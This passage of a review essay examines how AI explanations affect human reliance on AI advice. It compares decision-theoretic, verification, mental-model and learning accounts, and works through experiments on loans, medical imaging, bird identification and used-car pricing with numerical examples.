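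Fok and Weld call this case-by-case standard outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should follow the AI when she can expect it to do better than she would, and otherwise use her own judgement. By that standard she handled both loans well. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same point with a die, in the comments on a blog post by Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who works on the decision-theoretic account. An even-odds bet that a fair die will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4 is a good bet, even if the die then lands on 5.

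A person who knows only her own and the AI's track records can do no better than to always follow whichever is usually more accurate, and that can never produce complementary performance. She can do better if she also looks at the case. Photographers usually leave the exposure to the camera, but many override it in snow, which they know it handles badly. Similarly, someone who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms can accept its alarms and scrutinise the cases it doesn't flag. Fok and Weld think that an explanation seldom improves on this unless it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

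The two standards suit different purposes. A bank should count outcomes if it wants to know how much money it lost through bad advice. If it wants to know whether the officer needs training, it should look at her strategy, which requires estimating how accurate she and the software are on each kind of application.

### An ideal decision maker

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman turn the idea of grading reliance by a person's strategy into a calculation. Like Schemmer and colleagues, they count only cases where the AI's answer differs from the one the person would have given alone. They define the level of reliance as the probability that the person follows the AI in those cases.

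They then compare her with an ideal decision maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how often each party is right in similar cases, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. Suppose the officer and the software disagree on 100 yes-or-no loan decisions, so exactly one of them is right each time.

| Kind of application | Cases | Software right | Ideal follows software | Ideal, limited to 50 | Officer follows software |
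|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 40 | 90% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Short credit history | 30 | 60% | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Circumstances just changed | 30 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | | | 78 | 74 | 60 |

Always following the software would give 60 correct decisions and never following it would give 40, so the baseline is 60, the better of the two. The ideal decision maker reaches 78, so combining the two sources of advice could add at most 18 correct decisions, but the officer gains none of them.

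To find out why, Guo and colleagues calculate how well an ideal decision maker would do if she had to follow the software exactly as often as the officer does. The answer here is 74. The officer therefore loses 4 decisions because she follows the software 50 times instead of 70, and 14 because she picks the wrong 50. As shares of the possible gain, these are

loss from mis-reliance = (78 − 74) / 18 = 22%

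loss from poor discrimination = (74 − 60) / 18 = 78%

The split resembles the one between c and d′, but it measures both problems in correct decisions lost. The difference matters when the two answers are almost equally good. If the software were right half the time on short credit histories, how often the officer followed it there would make no difference, so the framework would count no loss. In this example, the ideal decision maker still follows 16 wrong recommendations. Each counts as overreliance if reliance is judged by outcome, but she couldn't have avoided them without also rejecting a larger number of right ones.

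Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In Bansal and colleagues' logic problems, people working with AI beat both baselines but fell far short of the ideal. Their analysis attributed nearly all of the loss to participants following the AI on the wrong questions. Participants also followed it somewhat too often, which the original researchers had blamed for the shortfall, but this accounted for little of the loss. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest, asking people to answer before they saw the AI's prediction reduced the loss from mis-reliance but slightly increased the loss from poor discrimination.

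The third experiment, by Lai and Tan, concerned fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision maker would have gained little from their opinions. The experiment is one of the 21 failures in Fok and Weld's table, and it would probably have failed with any explanation, verifiable or not.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision maker is assumed to know. If every case is unique, a naive calculation lets her learn the right answer to each one from the data, which no real person could do. Guo and colleagues used this benchmark for their main results. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases, but "poor discrimination" can still include not knowing things that no participant could have known.

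### Why an ideal decision maker needs no explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a result that at first looks fatal for explanations. Let R be the average score of an ideal decision maker with the information in brackets. If software computes the explanation from the case and its own prediction, then

R(case, prediction, explanation) = R(case, prediction)

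The proof relies on a theorem by the mathematician David Blackwell, but the idea is simple. An ideal decision maker knows how often each combination of facts leads to each outcome. Once she has seen the applicant's debts, the missed payment, the years in the same job and the 31% score, she knows exactly how likely such an applicant is to default. The feature weights follow from the same facts by a fixed calculation, so they can't change her estimate. Economists call such a signal a garbling of the original information. It usually loses some of that information and at best preserves all of it.

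By the same reasoning, a loan officer who sees everything the software sees doesn't need its prediction either, yet nobody concludes from this that predictions are useless to loan officers. The theorem implies that an explanation can help only if the person lacks some of the information or can't make full use of what she has.

Missing information is the simpler case. If the officer can't see the credit file, a chart that shows a missed payment gives her a new fact. An explanation can also add information from outside the case, such as the fact-checks that Zhu and colleagues added or an estimate of how likely the prediction is to be right. In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often leave such estimates out of explainable AI, even though the estimates inform people directly.

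For human limits, Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe three imperfect decision makers:

- **Misinformed.** She takes in only a blurred version of the case. An explanation helps if it is easier to use than the raw facts, for instance by drawing her attention to a debt on page six.
- **Misoptimising.** Her beliefs are sound, but she doesn't always choose the best action. An explanation helps if she can compare it with her own understanding and judge how far to trust the prediction.
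- **Uninformed.** She knows nothing about how the facts relate to the outcome. Feature weights mean nothing to her, and only a direct statement, such as the chance that the prediction is right, can help.

### Is there anything to gain?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend calculating two quantities before testing an explanation on people: how much an ideal decision maker would gain from seeing the individual cases instead of treating them all alike, and how much of that gain people's own decisions already achieve. If little of the gain is left, no explanation can do much by helping people use the information in a case better, and an experiment will probably find no effect.

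They applied this to two older experiments. In Bansal and colleagues' task of classifying reviews as positive or negative, the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what participants' decisions already reflected, and their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, participants had much more to gain from the explanations, which raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points.

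The match is encouraging, although both results were known in advance. But one of the helpful explanations for hotel reviews highlighted words at random. It raised accuracy by 7 points (95% interval 3 to 10), compared with 10 points (7 to 13) for real highlights. Random highlights can't reveal information about a review. Highlighting of any kind probably made people follow the AI more often, and the AI was much more accurate than they were, so most of the apparent benefit may have had little to do with information.

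Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the approach in a new experiment, reported in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI. Two of the six facts about each house were labeled "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so participants couldn't use them. The researchers made two equally accurate AIs, one that used all six facts and one that used only the four people could understand. Participants saw either no explanation, ordinary feature weights, or feature weights with highlights on the facts that gave the AI information people had lacked.

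With the better-informed AI, people's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points without an explanation and by about the same amount (5.88) with feature weights, which describe the AI's calculation. It fell by 6.94 points with the highlights, which showed people where the AI had more information than they did.

With the other AI, the highlights seem to have made people improve less. Errors fell by 5.31 points with highlights and by an average of 5.96 across all three groups, so if the groups were of similar size, the average drop in the two without highlights must have been about 6.3. Highlights that showed where the AI had an advantage thus helped only when that advantage was substantial. The researchers acknowledge that they created the advantage by disguising two facts, whereas a real method for generating explanations would have to identify it.

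### One answer or better beliefs

The house-price result is hard to reconcile with a strict version of Fok and Weld's theory, because nobody could verify a price from the highlights. It doesn't refute the theory, because the researchers measured improvement over people working alone, while Fok and Weld's claim is about outperforming both those people and the AI. But it is arithmetically possible to outperform both without verifying the AI's answers.

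Suppose the software is right in 80% of loan decisions, and the officer working alone is right in 70%. The explanation contains something odd in 30% of cases, and the software is right in only 45% of those, compared with 95% of the rest. If the officer decides for herself when she notices something odd and follows the software otherwise, she is right in 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 87.5% of cases. She is then more accurate than either the software or she would be alone, although she never establishes whether any particular recommendation is correct.

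Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject the claim that explanations must be verifiable. They argue that it holds only for explanations that directly reveal the truth, and that it ignores what people can learn by combining an explanation with the case and the prediction.

Fok and Weld could reply that noticing something odd is partial verification, which their spectrum already allows for. They concede that explanations have sometimes helped people by exposing glaring errors. But a broader definition of verification means the theory rules out less. If verification includes any clue that makes a wrong answer look less likely, the theory reduces to the undisputed claim that explanations help people reject wrong answers when they help people recognise them. Its distinctive claim is stricter: a clue that doesn't settle the answer will rarely be enough.

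The information account has the opposite problem. It can show in advance that an explanation has little to offer, and a large improvement through better use of the case would then count against it. But when people could gain much from an explanation and don't, the account can only attribute this to a failure to extract the information. To predict which explanations will succeed, it needs a theory of how people fall short of the ideal, and the three imperfect decision makers are only a rough version of one. In practice, both accounts require an explanation to provide information about the right answer, which even a perfectly faithful description of the AI may not do.

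### Diagnosis before the truth is known

The accounts are easier to tell apart in medicine, because a doctor usually has to act before anyone knows the truth. In an example from Guo, Ustun and Hullman, a biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary one scores 0, and doing nothing scores a fixed amount in between, say 0.5. With these values, the doctor should order a biopsy whenever she thinks disease is more than 50% likely, which she can judge without verifying the AI's answer.

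Suppose the AI raises an alarm for 100 patients and 70 of them have the disease. The explanation marks the part of the X-ray that most influenced the AI. The mark falls on the lung in 90% of the correct alarms and 60% of the false ones.

| | Mark on the lung | Mark elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 63 | 7 |
| Patients without it | 18 | 12 |
| Chance of disease | 78% | 37% |

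Without the explanation, the doctor orders 100 biopsies and scores 70. With it, she orders 81 and scores 63 + 19 × 0.5 = 72.5. The explanation improves her decisions on average, but it doesn't verify any of the AI's answers, and seven patients with the disease go without a biopsy. Fok and Weld warn about this outcome when an AI is right for the wrong reason. The doctor made no mistake with those seven patients under the strategy-graded standard.

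The gain also depends on the stakes. If missing the disease were harmful enough to justify a biopsy at any chance above 30%, the doctor would order one for all 100 patients regardless of the mark, and the same explanation would bring no gain.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman used hospital records of chest X-rays to study heart problems, with blood tests as the ground truth. An ideal decision maker who used all the information in the X-rays would score about 0.12 higher than one who treated all patients alike, a gain of roughly 25%. But the explanations contained little of that information. Explanations that showed similar cases contained more of it than those that showed feature weights, but neither added much to what the radiologists' reports already implied. The AI models' predictions look more promising, because a related analysis by Guo, Wu and colleagues found that the models and radiologists'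 reports each contained information that the other lacked.

These are calculations about what the data contain. The researchers inferred the doctors' decisions from written reports by a fixed rule, and no doctor saw the explanations. They did not test whether an explanation could help a radiologist get more information from the image itself, where most of the potential gain lies.

Doctors can, however, verify parts of an explanation even when they can't verify the diagnosis. If the explanation cites a raised blood value, the doctor can look it up, and if the value comes from last year's test, she has good reason to doubt the conclusion. The loan officer who knows that an applicant has cleared her debts can likewise check a claim about those debts. Checking a premise gives them a better estimate of whether the advice is right, so in practice people often get this information by checking. Checking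 can also mislead them, because an AI can draw the wrong conclusion from facts that are all true.

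## Accounts based on mental models and learning

In accounts based on mental models, an explanation works by changing what a person believes about the AI or the task, so its effect depends on what she believed before. For example, a doctor who notices that a blood value comes from last year's test can doubt the AI's conclusion only because she already knows that such values change. The changed beliefs also persist after the case, so a loan officer who has read 200 explanations may judge the next application differently from a colleague who has read two, even if that application comes with no explanation.

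### Two things to learn

The officer could learn when the software fails, or she could learn what makes applicants default.

| | When the AI fails | How the task works |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a lesson | The software goes wrong when the credit file is out of date | A missed payment matters more than a short time in the job |
| Use after the bank removes the AI | None | The same as before |
| Result if the lesson is false | She follows wrong advice or rejects right advice | She makes the mistake herself, with or without the AI |

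In a single yes-or-no case, the two kinds of knowledge are the same, because anyone who knows that a recommendation is wrong also knows the right answer. Over many cases, a person can gain one while losing the other. Suppose the officer is right in 70% of cases and the software in 80%, and their mistakes are independent. At least one of them is right in 94% of cases, so she has a lot to gain from knowing when to override. If she studies the explanations until she decides exactly as the software does, her own accuracy rises to 80%, but she makes all of its mistakes and can't catch any of them.

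### What people have to know already

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish between understanding the task, understanding how the AI behaves and understanding where it errs. Most explanations come from the AI model alone, so they describe only its behaviour. They argue that people who bring no intuitions about the task can't use such explanations to better understand the task or the AI's errors, and so can't achieve complementary performance. For example, when the officer reads that existing debts added 14 percentage points to the risk, she can tell that this is too much only if she has her own idea of how much debts should add.

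In this argument, a person's understanding is fixed, so it leaves out what she might learn from seeing the AI succeed and fail. It also doesn't cover explanations that contain outside facts, such as whether similar past customers repaid.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how people apply their intuitions, meaning beliefs and rules of thumb drawn from knowledge or experience. They asked 26 people, most experienced with machine learning, to think aloud as they made decisions. Half judged from a census profile whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant decided 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with an AI that was wrong on six. Eight cases came with feature-based explanations, and the other eight came with the two most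 similar cases from the AI's training data, each shown with the AI's answer and the true one.

Participants overrode the AI because of three kinds of intuition. Some had a strong intuition about the outcome. One participant, for example, knew that truck drivers hauling private goods earn well and ignored the prediction. Others had intuitions about the features, such as that age should count for more than education, and looked in the explanation for evidence against the AI's answer. Others had intuitions about the AI's limits and took certain cases as a sign that it was unreliable.

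With examples, participants did better than they or the AI did alone. With feature-based explanations, they did no better than on their own and followed more wrong advice. Chen and colleagues suggest that the highlighted words kept people from forming an opinion first. One participant complained that the highlights made them "think less". When the explanations were examples, people could read the case before turning to them. The examples also gave people correct answers to compare with the AI's.

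These comparisons are exploratory, and nobody saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the study can't show whether either type was better than none. It does show that explanations can change the intuitions people use to check the AI. One participant saw the prediction "professor" beside highlighted medical words, decided that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the answer. The explanation had changed a belief that might otherwise have led the participant to reject the answer.

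### Comparing the AI's explanation with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, give a more exact account. Before seeing an explanation, people expect the AI to answer as they would. They then compare the AI's explanation with the one they would give for each possible answer, and shift their expectation towards the answer whose explanation matches best.

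The theory covers saliency maps, which are feature-based explanations that mark the parts of an image that mattered to the AI. Suppose the AI labelled a photo either A or B. A person's belief that it chose A, after seeing the map, is

P(A | map) = P(A) · L(A) / [P(A) · L(A) + P(B) · L(B)]

P(A) is her belief beforehand. L(A) measures how likely she would be to give this map as her own explanation for A:

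L(A) = λ · exp(−λ · (1 − s))

Here s is the similarity between the AI's map and the one she would draw for A, and λ sets how fast L falls as the maps become less alike. To compute s, one multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel, adds up the products, and divides the total by the square root of each map's sum of squares. The result is 1 if the maps mark the same areas in the same proportions and 0 if they don't overlap. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on how people generalise from one thing to another.

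For example, a person looks at a photo of a toaster with a quill beside it and is 70% sure that the AI said "toaster". The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the one she would draw for a toaster and 0.8 to the one she would draw for a quill. If λ is 4, the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by exp(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4, and she is now 76% sure that the AI said "quill".

In a preregistered test, participants guessed which of two labels the AI had chosen for each of 89 images, 59 of which it had misclassified. Forty-one people saw only the images and 46 also saw saliency maps. The researchers collected human-drawn maps by having other participants outline the areas they considered important for each label.

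When participants predicted the AI's answer without maps, they chose the true label 73% of the time, which fits the idea that they expected the AI to see what they saw. Maps made their predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and about three points less accurate when it was right. The model predicted a gain of 12 points and a loss of two. Across images, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers.

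That correlation overstates the evidence for the similarity rule, because the model starts from the answers of the group without maps and would do fairly well even if the maps had no effect. Stronger evidence is that the model predicted people's answers better than a version without the similarity rule (p = 0.006). It also predicted them better than a version that compared the maps by simple pixel differences (p = 0.02).

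Yang and colleagues measured whether people could predict the AI's answer, not whether they followed it. In an AI-advised decision, the person already knows the AI's answer, so the theory needs a further assumption, for instance that advice seems less sound when its explanation differs from the one the person would give. Her ability to tell right advice from wrong would then depend on how often strange explanations accompany wrong answers. Yang and colleagues note that an AI sometimes attends to strange features even when it is right. The model also does not include learning, so it explains why prior beliefs matter but not how they change.

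### How explanations change beliefs

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) measured that change in two experiments. In the first, 607 people recruited online decided whether to lend money to strangers. Each investor could keep her 10 units or lend them. If she lent them, she ended with 20 if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. She saw ten facts about each borrower, such as how patient and competitive he was.

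Participants decided on 10 borrowers alone, then made 20 decisions with an AI's prediction, then decided on the first 10 borrowers again without help. About half also saw feature weights during the middle stage. Nobody learned whether their decisions had been right.

| Correct decisions | Before, alone | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
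| Prediction and feature weights | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Explanations changed how people weighed the facts afterwards, but predictions alone had no measurable effect. While people could see the explanations, they put more weight on competitiveness and patience, the traits that most affected the AI's predictions. They put less weight on agreeableness, which mattered most to the participants but hardly affected the AI's predictions. After the AI was gone, people kept the changes that agreed with their existing views, the extra weight on competitiveness and patience, but went back to giving agreeableness as much weight as before.

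Most of the harm came from how participants treated competitiveness. They already avoided the most competitive borrowers, and the explanations encouraged this. When the AI predicted that such a borrower would repay, participants who saw explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who didn't. The AI's prediction already took competitiveness into account, so these participants were in effect counting it twice.

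This was especially harmful here because most borrowers repaid: 77% of the most competitive and 80% of the others. Someone who always lent would have been right more often than the AI, which was right about 69% of the time. Anything that made people warier of lending was therefore likely to lower their accuracy, and the same explanations might have done less harm if more borrowers had defaulted.

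The second experiment tested 153 people from the German property industry, who had almost 14 years' experience on average. They estimated how much a balcony, the city and the local share of Green voters each added to an apartment's price per square metre. They then priced eight apartments alone, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and explanations showing feature weights. Afterwards, they gave their estimates again. Their estimates changed by about €166 without help, €165 with predictions alone and €299 with predictions and explanations.

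Bauer and colleagues describe the new belief as a weighted average:

new belief = a · old belief + (1 − a) · explanation

Explanations increased the weight experts put on the AI's figure by about 25 percentage points. The weight was 0.30 when the figure pointed in the opposite direction to the expert's belief and 0.47 when it pointed in the same direction. When experts were confident in their belief, the gap was wider, with weights of 0.15 and 0.45 respectively.

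Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because a person updating by Bayes' rule should give evidence the same weight whether or not she likes it. That holds if she knows how reliable the evidence is. If she doesn't, she may reasonably distrust an explanation that contradicts something she has good grounds to believe, so the pattern doesn't prove that the experts were irrational. Still, the explanations did less to correct firm mistakes than to reinforce firm beliefs.

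Participants also applied what they had learned to another market. The AI had learned from large western cities that apartments cost more in districts with many Green voters. Participants then priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller eastern city with a very different market. When its district had few Green voters, those who had seen explanations estimated €3,140 on average, compared with €5,141 among those who had seen only predictions. When it had many, the averages were €6,092 and €4,600. Each average comes from a few dozen people at most, and the second difference is only weakly significant. Estimates were no less accurate overall among those who had seen explanations, so the experiment shows that they applied the AI's pattern in Chemnitz but not that this made their estimates worse.

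### Learning that helps

If explanations work by changing users' beliefs, their effects should grow with practice and feedback and persist after the AI is removed. Explanations should also sometimes pass the AI's errors on to users. The lending experiment supports the last two predictions, but the lasting effect was harmful.

In *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people to tell apart four kinds of black bird. Participants classified eight pictures alone, then 16 with an AI that was wrong on half of them, then eight more alone. Those who saw only the AI's answers got, on average, 0.19 fewer pictures right in the last eight than in the first eight. Those who also saw example pictures of the predicted species and of a similar one got 0.63 more right.

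Nobody received feedback here either, but the example pictures carried correct labels, so people could learn from them even when the AI's answer was wrong. Feature weights don't come with correct answers that people could learn from in this way. This difference may partly explain why explanations helped people learn about birds but taught them harmful lessons about borrowers.

The difference in learning was barely significant (p = 0.04), and the group with examples started slightly lower, which left it more room to improve. The examples did not significantly change how well people relied on the AI. Participants who learned more were somewhat better at keeping their correct answers when the AI contradicted them (r = 0.18, p = 0.07), but attentive people may do better at both.

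### Explanations with feedback

Feedback should matter because it lets people check explanations against outcomes. If a loan officer learns that several applicants whom the software had marked down for old debts went on to repay, she can work out that it gives old debts too much weight. Without feedback, each of those explanations seems to her like more evidence that old debts predict default.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, December 2025) reanalysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. Only 10 of them told participants the correct answers during the main task. The table shows how far people working with an AI outperformed the better of the person alone and the AI alone, in standard deviations with 95% intervals.

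| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

Among studies with explanations, results were 0.60 higher with feedback than without it (0 to 0.94). Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help people and AI together outperform either alone only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

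The effect of explanations with feedback could still be zero or negative. The estimate comes from five publications, and more than half of its 65 results come from Bansal and colleagues' experiments, where people sometimes achieved complementary performance without explanations too.

None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally. Those that gave feedback also differed from the others in their tasks and in whether people or the AI performed better, which mattered a great deal in the original meta-analysis. Feedback also doesn't always prevent overreliance. In the experiment on persuasive language-model explanations, participants received feedback, but explanations still increased their reliance on wrong predictions.

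### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can also feel that they have learned something when they haven't. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this "illusion of explanatory depth" by asking people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks, then to write out how the devices worked. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower.

AI explanations might produce the same illusion. The officer reads that debts added 14 points, feels that she now understands the software, and stops looking for its mistakes. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty, 2023) warns that simplified explanations could give people a sense of understanding without real learning. It also cites evidence that people can learn more by producing an explanation than by receiving one.

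*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) attributes the results of an experiment at Delft University of Technology to the illusion. In the experiment, 306 people each decided ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about seven of them. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, including feature weights and counterfactuals, through a dashboard, a scripted chat, a scripted chat tailored to the factors they had named as important, or a chat with a language model.

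| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Tailored chat | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Every form of explanation made people much worse at resisting wrong advice. People also switched to right advice more often, though this increase was significant only for the scripted chat. Accuracy barely changed. Each person saw just three wrong recommendations, so the rates in the second row are imprecise.

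The illusion is a plausible cause, but He and colleagues inferred it rather than measured it. People with the dashboard or a scripted chat found the AI more understandable and predictable than people who saw only advice, and they relied on it more. Both results could also occur if the explanations had simply persuaded them. People in the language-model group scored worst on the study's objective test of understanding, but they did not rate their own understanding significantly higher than the other groups with explanations did. The test compared the three factors people said had influenced them with the three that most influenced the AI's advice, so someone who understood the AI but disagreed with it would have scored badly. People in the language-model group also spent almost three times as long on the study as those who saw only advice, and may have been tired.

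To show the illusion directly, researchers would have to ask people to rate how well they understand the AI, explain how it reaches its answers, and then rate their understanding again. A drop in the ratings would show that people had been overconfident, and those whose ratings dropped most should also have followed wrong advice most often.

### What one session can show

Most experiments give people little chance to learn. In the studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, 332 of the 370 experimental conditions took place in a single session, and the median number of cases was 30. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, 30 cases contain about six errors. If outdated files cause a third of those errors, the officer sees that kind of mistake about twice, which is hardly enough to recognise a pattern even with feedback.

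A small average effect in such experiments is therefore weak evidence of what explanations do over months of use. Explanations may help more as people discover where the AI fails, or do more harm as people adopt its mistakes. An average over the whole session can't show whether the effect improves or worsens even within that session, and only three of the 10 studies with feedback reported how results changed from case to case.

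Defenders of learning accounts can't blame every null result on too little practice, though. Explanations changed people's beliefs after 20 borrowers in one study and eight apartments in another, so one session is evidently enough for some effects. Defenders who use this argument have to say beforehand how much practice would be enough, and for which kind of learning.

More time on the job won't necessarily provide the missing feedback either, because the loan officer never learns whether the applicants she refuses would have repaid. If the software wrongly recommends refusing people with old debts and she follows it, she will never see an outcome that reveals the mistake, and each explanation will make the mistaken rule seem more like something she has learned from experience.

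## How the accounts could be tested against one another

Suppose that after a year with the software, the loan officer catches more of its mistakes than she used to. She may have learned where it fails, found its explanations easier to check, or had more to lose from a bad loan. Each account can explain the improvement after the fact. To choose between them, an experimenter has to make a change for which the accounts predict different results.

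### What each account predicts

The table shows what each account predicts after each of six changes to a baseline in which an AI gives a real explanation with its advice. W is willingness to follow advice and D is discrimination. Arrows show a predicted rise or fall, "=" means no predicted change, and "?" means the account makes no prediction.

| | Empty explanation of equal length | Advice easier to check | Higher reward | Format that suits the task | Feedback added | AI removed afterwards |
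|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | W ↓, D = | W ↑, D = | W ↓, D = | ? | W ↑ or ↓, D = | ? |
| Cognitive fit | W ?, D ↓ | W ?, D ↑ | ? | W ?, D ↑ | ? | ? |
| Quick and careful thinking | W =, D = | W =, D = | W ↓, D ↑ | W ↑, D = | ? | ? |
| Effort and reward | W ↑, D ↓ | W ↓, D ↑ | W ↓, D ↑ | W ↓, D ↑ | ? | ? |
| Checking and information | W ?, D ↓ | W ?, D ↑ | W =, D = | ? | W ?, D ↑ | ? |
| Mental models and learning | W ?, D ↓ | W ?, D ↑ | ? | ? | W ?, D ↑ | Own accuracy ↑ or ↓ |
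| Where accounts agree | Four predict D ↓ | Four predict D ↑ | Three predict W ↓, two D ↑ | Two predict D ↑ | Two predict D ↑ | Only one predicts anything |

A result can contradict "=" but not "?". Cognitive-fit theory, for example, doesn't cover rewards, so the effect of a bonus is not evidence for or against it.

Each row gives the simplest version of an account, and its defenders may dispute some cells. The trust row assumes that people trust or distrust the AI as a whole. If their trust varied from case to case, discrimination could change too. The row for quick and careful thinking describes people who skim unless they have a reason not to. The effects in the bottom row should grow with practice. The last column is about people's own accuracy once the AI is gone, since there is then no advice to follow. That accuracy will affect their discrimination if the AI returns.

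Removing the explanation's content separates the trust and quick-thinking accounts from the other four, but it doesn't separate those four from one another, because they all predict that discrimination will fall. Making advice easier to check doesn't separate the four either. Raising the reward does, because the effort account predicts better discrimination and the checking account predicts no change. An experiment that varies both the ease of checking and the reward can therefore separate more accounts than one that varies either alone.

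### Why existing results fit several accounts

Most experiments compare advice with an explanation to advice without one. Adding an explanation puts more text on the screen, makes the AI look more open, slows the person down and may give them new information, all at once. More than one account can therefore explain a rise or a fall in reliance.

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows the problem even though it measured more than most. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, and three independent car experts had decided the right answers. A language model judged each car from its photographs and specifications and was right 75% of the time. All participants saw the model's verdicts, and half also saw a rationale. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates using the formulas for d′ and c given at the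 start.

| | No rationale | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Followed wrong advice | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Correct decisions | 62.4% | 65.4% |
| d′ | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| c | −0.39 | −0.49 |

People followed right advice more often with a rationale, and the change for wrong advice could be due to chance. The experiment neither establishes nor rules out a modest gain in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. A rough 95% interval for the change in d′, which measures that ability, runs from −0.1 to +0.3, and it would be wider if it accounted for there being only 16 cars with wrong advice in the pool of 64.

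At least four accounts fit these figures. The rationales may have made the AI seem more trustworthy, or people may have taken fluent text as a sign of competence without reading it closely. Reading a rationale critically may have taken as much effort as judging the car. Or the rationales may have contained nothing a buyer could use to verify a price.

Accuracy alone would have been even less informative if the AI had been right only half the time. If people had still followed its advice at the same rates, accuracy would have risen by about one point instead of three.

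The same experiment also tested a cue that was uninformative by design. Half the participants saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not these verdicts agreed. When they agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, and the share of wrong advice they followed from 62.5% to 75.0%. This was almost entirely a change in willingness to follow advice, with c falling from −0.43 to −0.76 and d′ staying near 0.2. Agreement may have increased trust or served as a shortcut. People may also have reasonably inferred that advice is more likely to be right when two assessments agree, and without feedback they could not learn that this wasn't true here.

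A staged experiment can at least separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports one in which 27 master's students solved up to 16 visual puzzles for money. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation (either a rationale or a heatmap). Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 alone, 3.61 after the AI's answer, and 3.81 after the explanation. Only the explanation raised confidence significantly (p = 0.01), though it did not improve accuracy.

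In the 206 cases where a student's first answer differed from the AI's, accuracy when the AI was wrong was 34% with or without an explanation. When the AI was right, accuracy was 65% without an explanation and 62% with one. Students could be correct in those cases only by following the AI's advice, so the explanations did not make them follow correct advice more often. This is some evidence against the prediction that explanations make people follow all advice more, but with 27 students, a small increase could easily have gone undetected.

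The rise in confidence fits both an illusion of understanding and the idea that fluent text reassures people who skim it. It might also have come from answering the same question a third time, which can't be ruled out because no group saw an uninformative text at that stage. The published figures are also not enough to calculate d′, because the puzzles had eight possible answers and a student who got one wrong may have followed the AI's wrong answer or chosen a different wrong answer. Giving half the students an uninformative text of equal length, and recording which answer each student chose, would fix both problems.

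Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, varied whether the explanation was correct independently of whether the advice was. They asked 136 people to identify the birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. Some participants saw explanations in words, and others saw three similar photographs. The AI was wrong about half the birds, and half the explanations were correct both when it was right and when it was wrong. An explanation counted as correct if it matched the species the AI named, so a correct explanation of wrong advice was a good argument for a wrong answer.

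That is how it worked on the participants who knew the most about birds. When wrong advice contradicted their right answer, those who saw photographs kept their answer 57% of the time if the photographs didn't match the advice, but only 29% of the time if the photographs matched. Matching photographs also made them accept right advice more often. Verbal explanations had much smaller effects.

These results count against the idea that people respond only to the presence of an explanation. They can't show whether its content helps people tell right advice from wrong, because matching explanations appeared equally often with both. Suppose a person follows 80% of advice that has a matching explanation and 50% of the rest. In this experiment, she would follow 65% of both right and wrong advice, and d′ would be zero. If a real system gave matching explanations with 90% of its right answers and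 50% of its wrong ones, she would follow 77% of right advice and 65% of wrong advice, and d′ would be 0.35.

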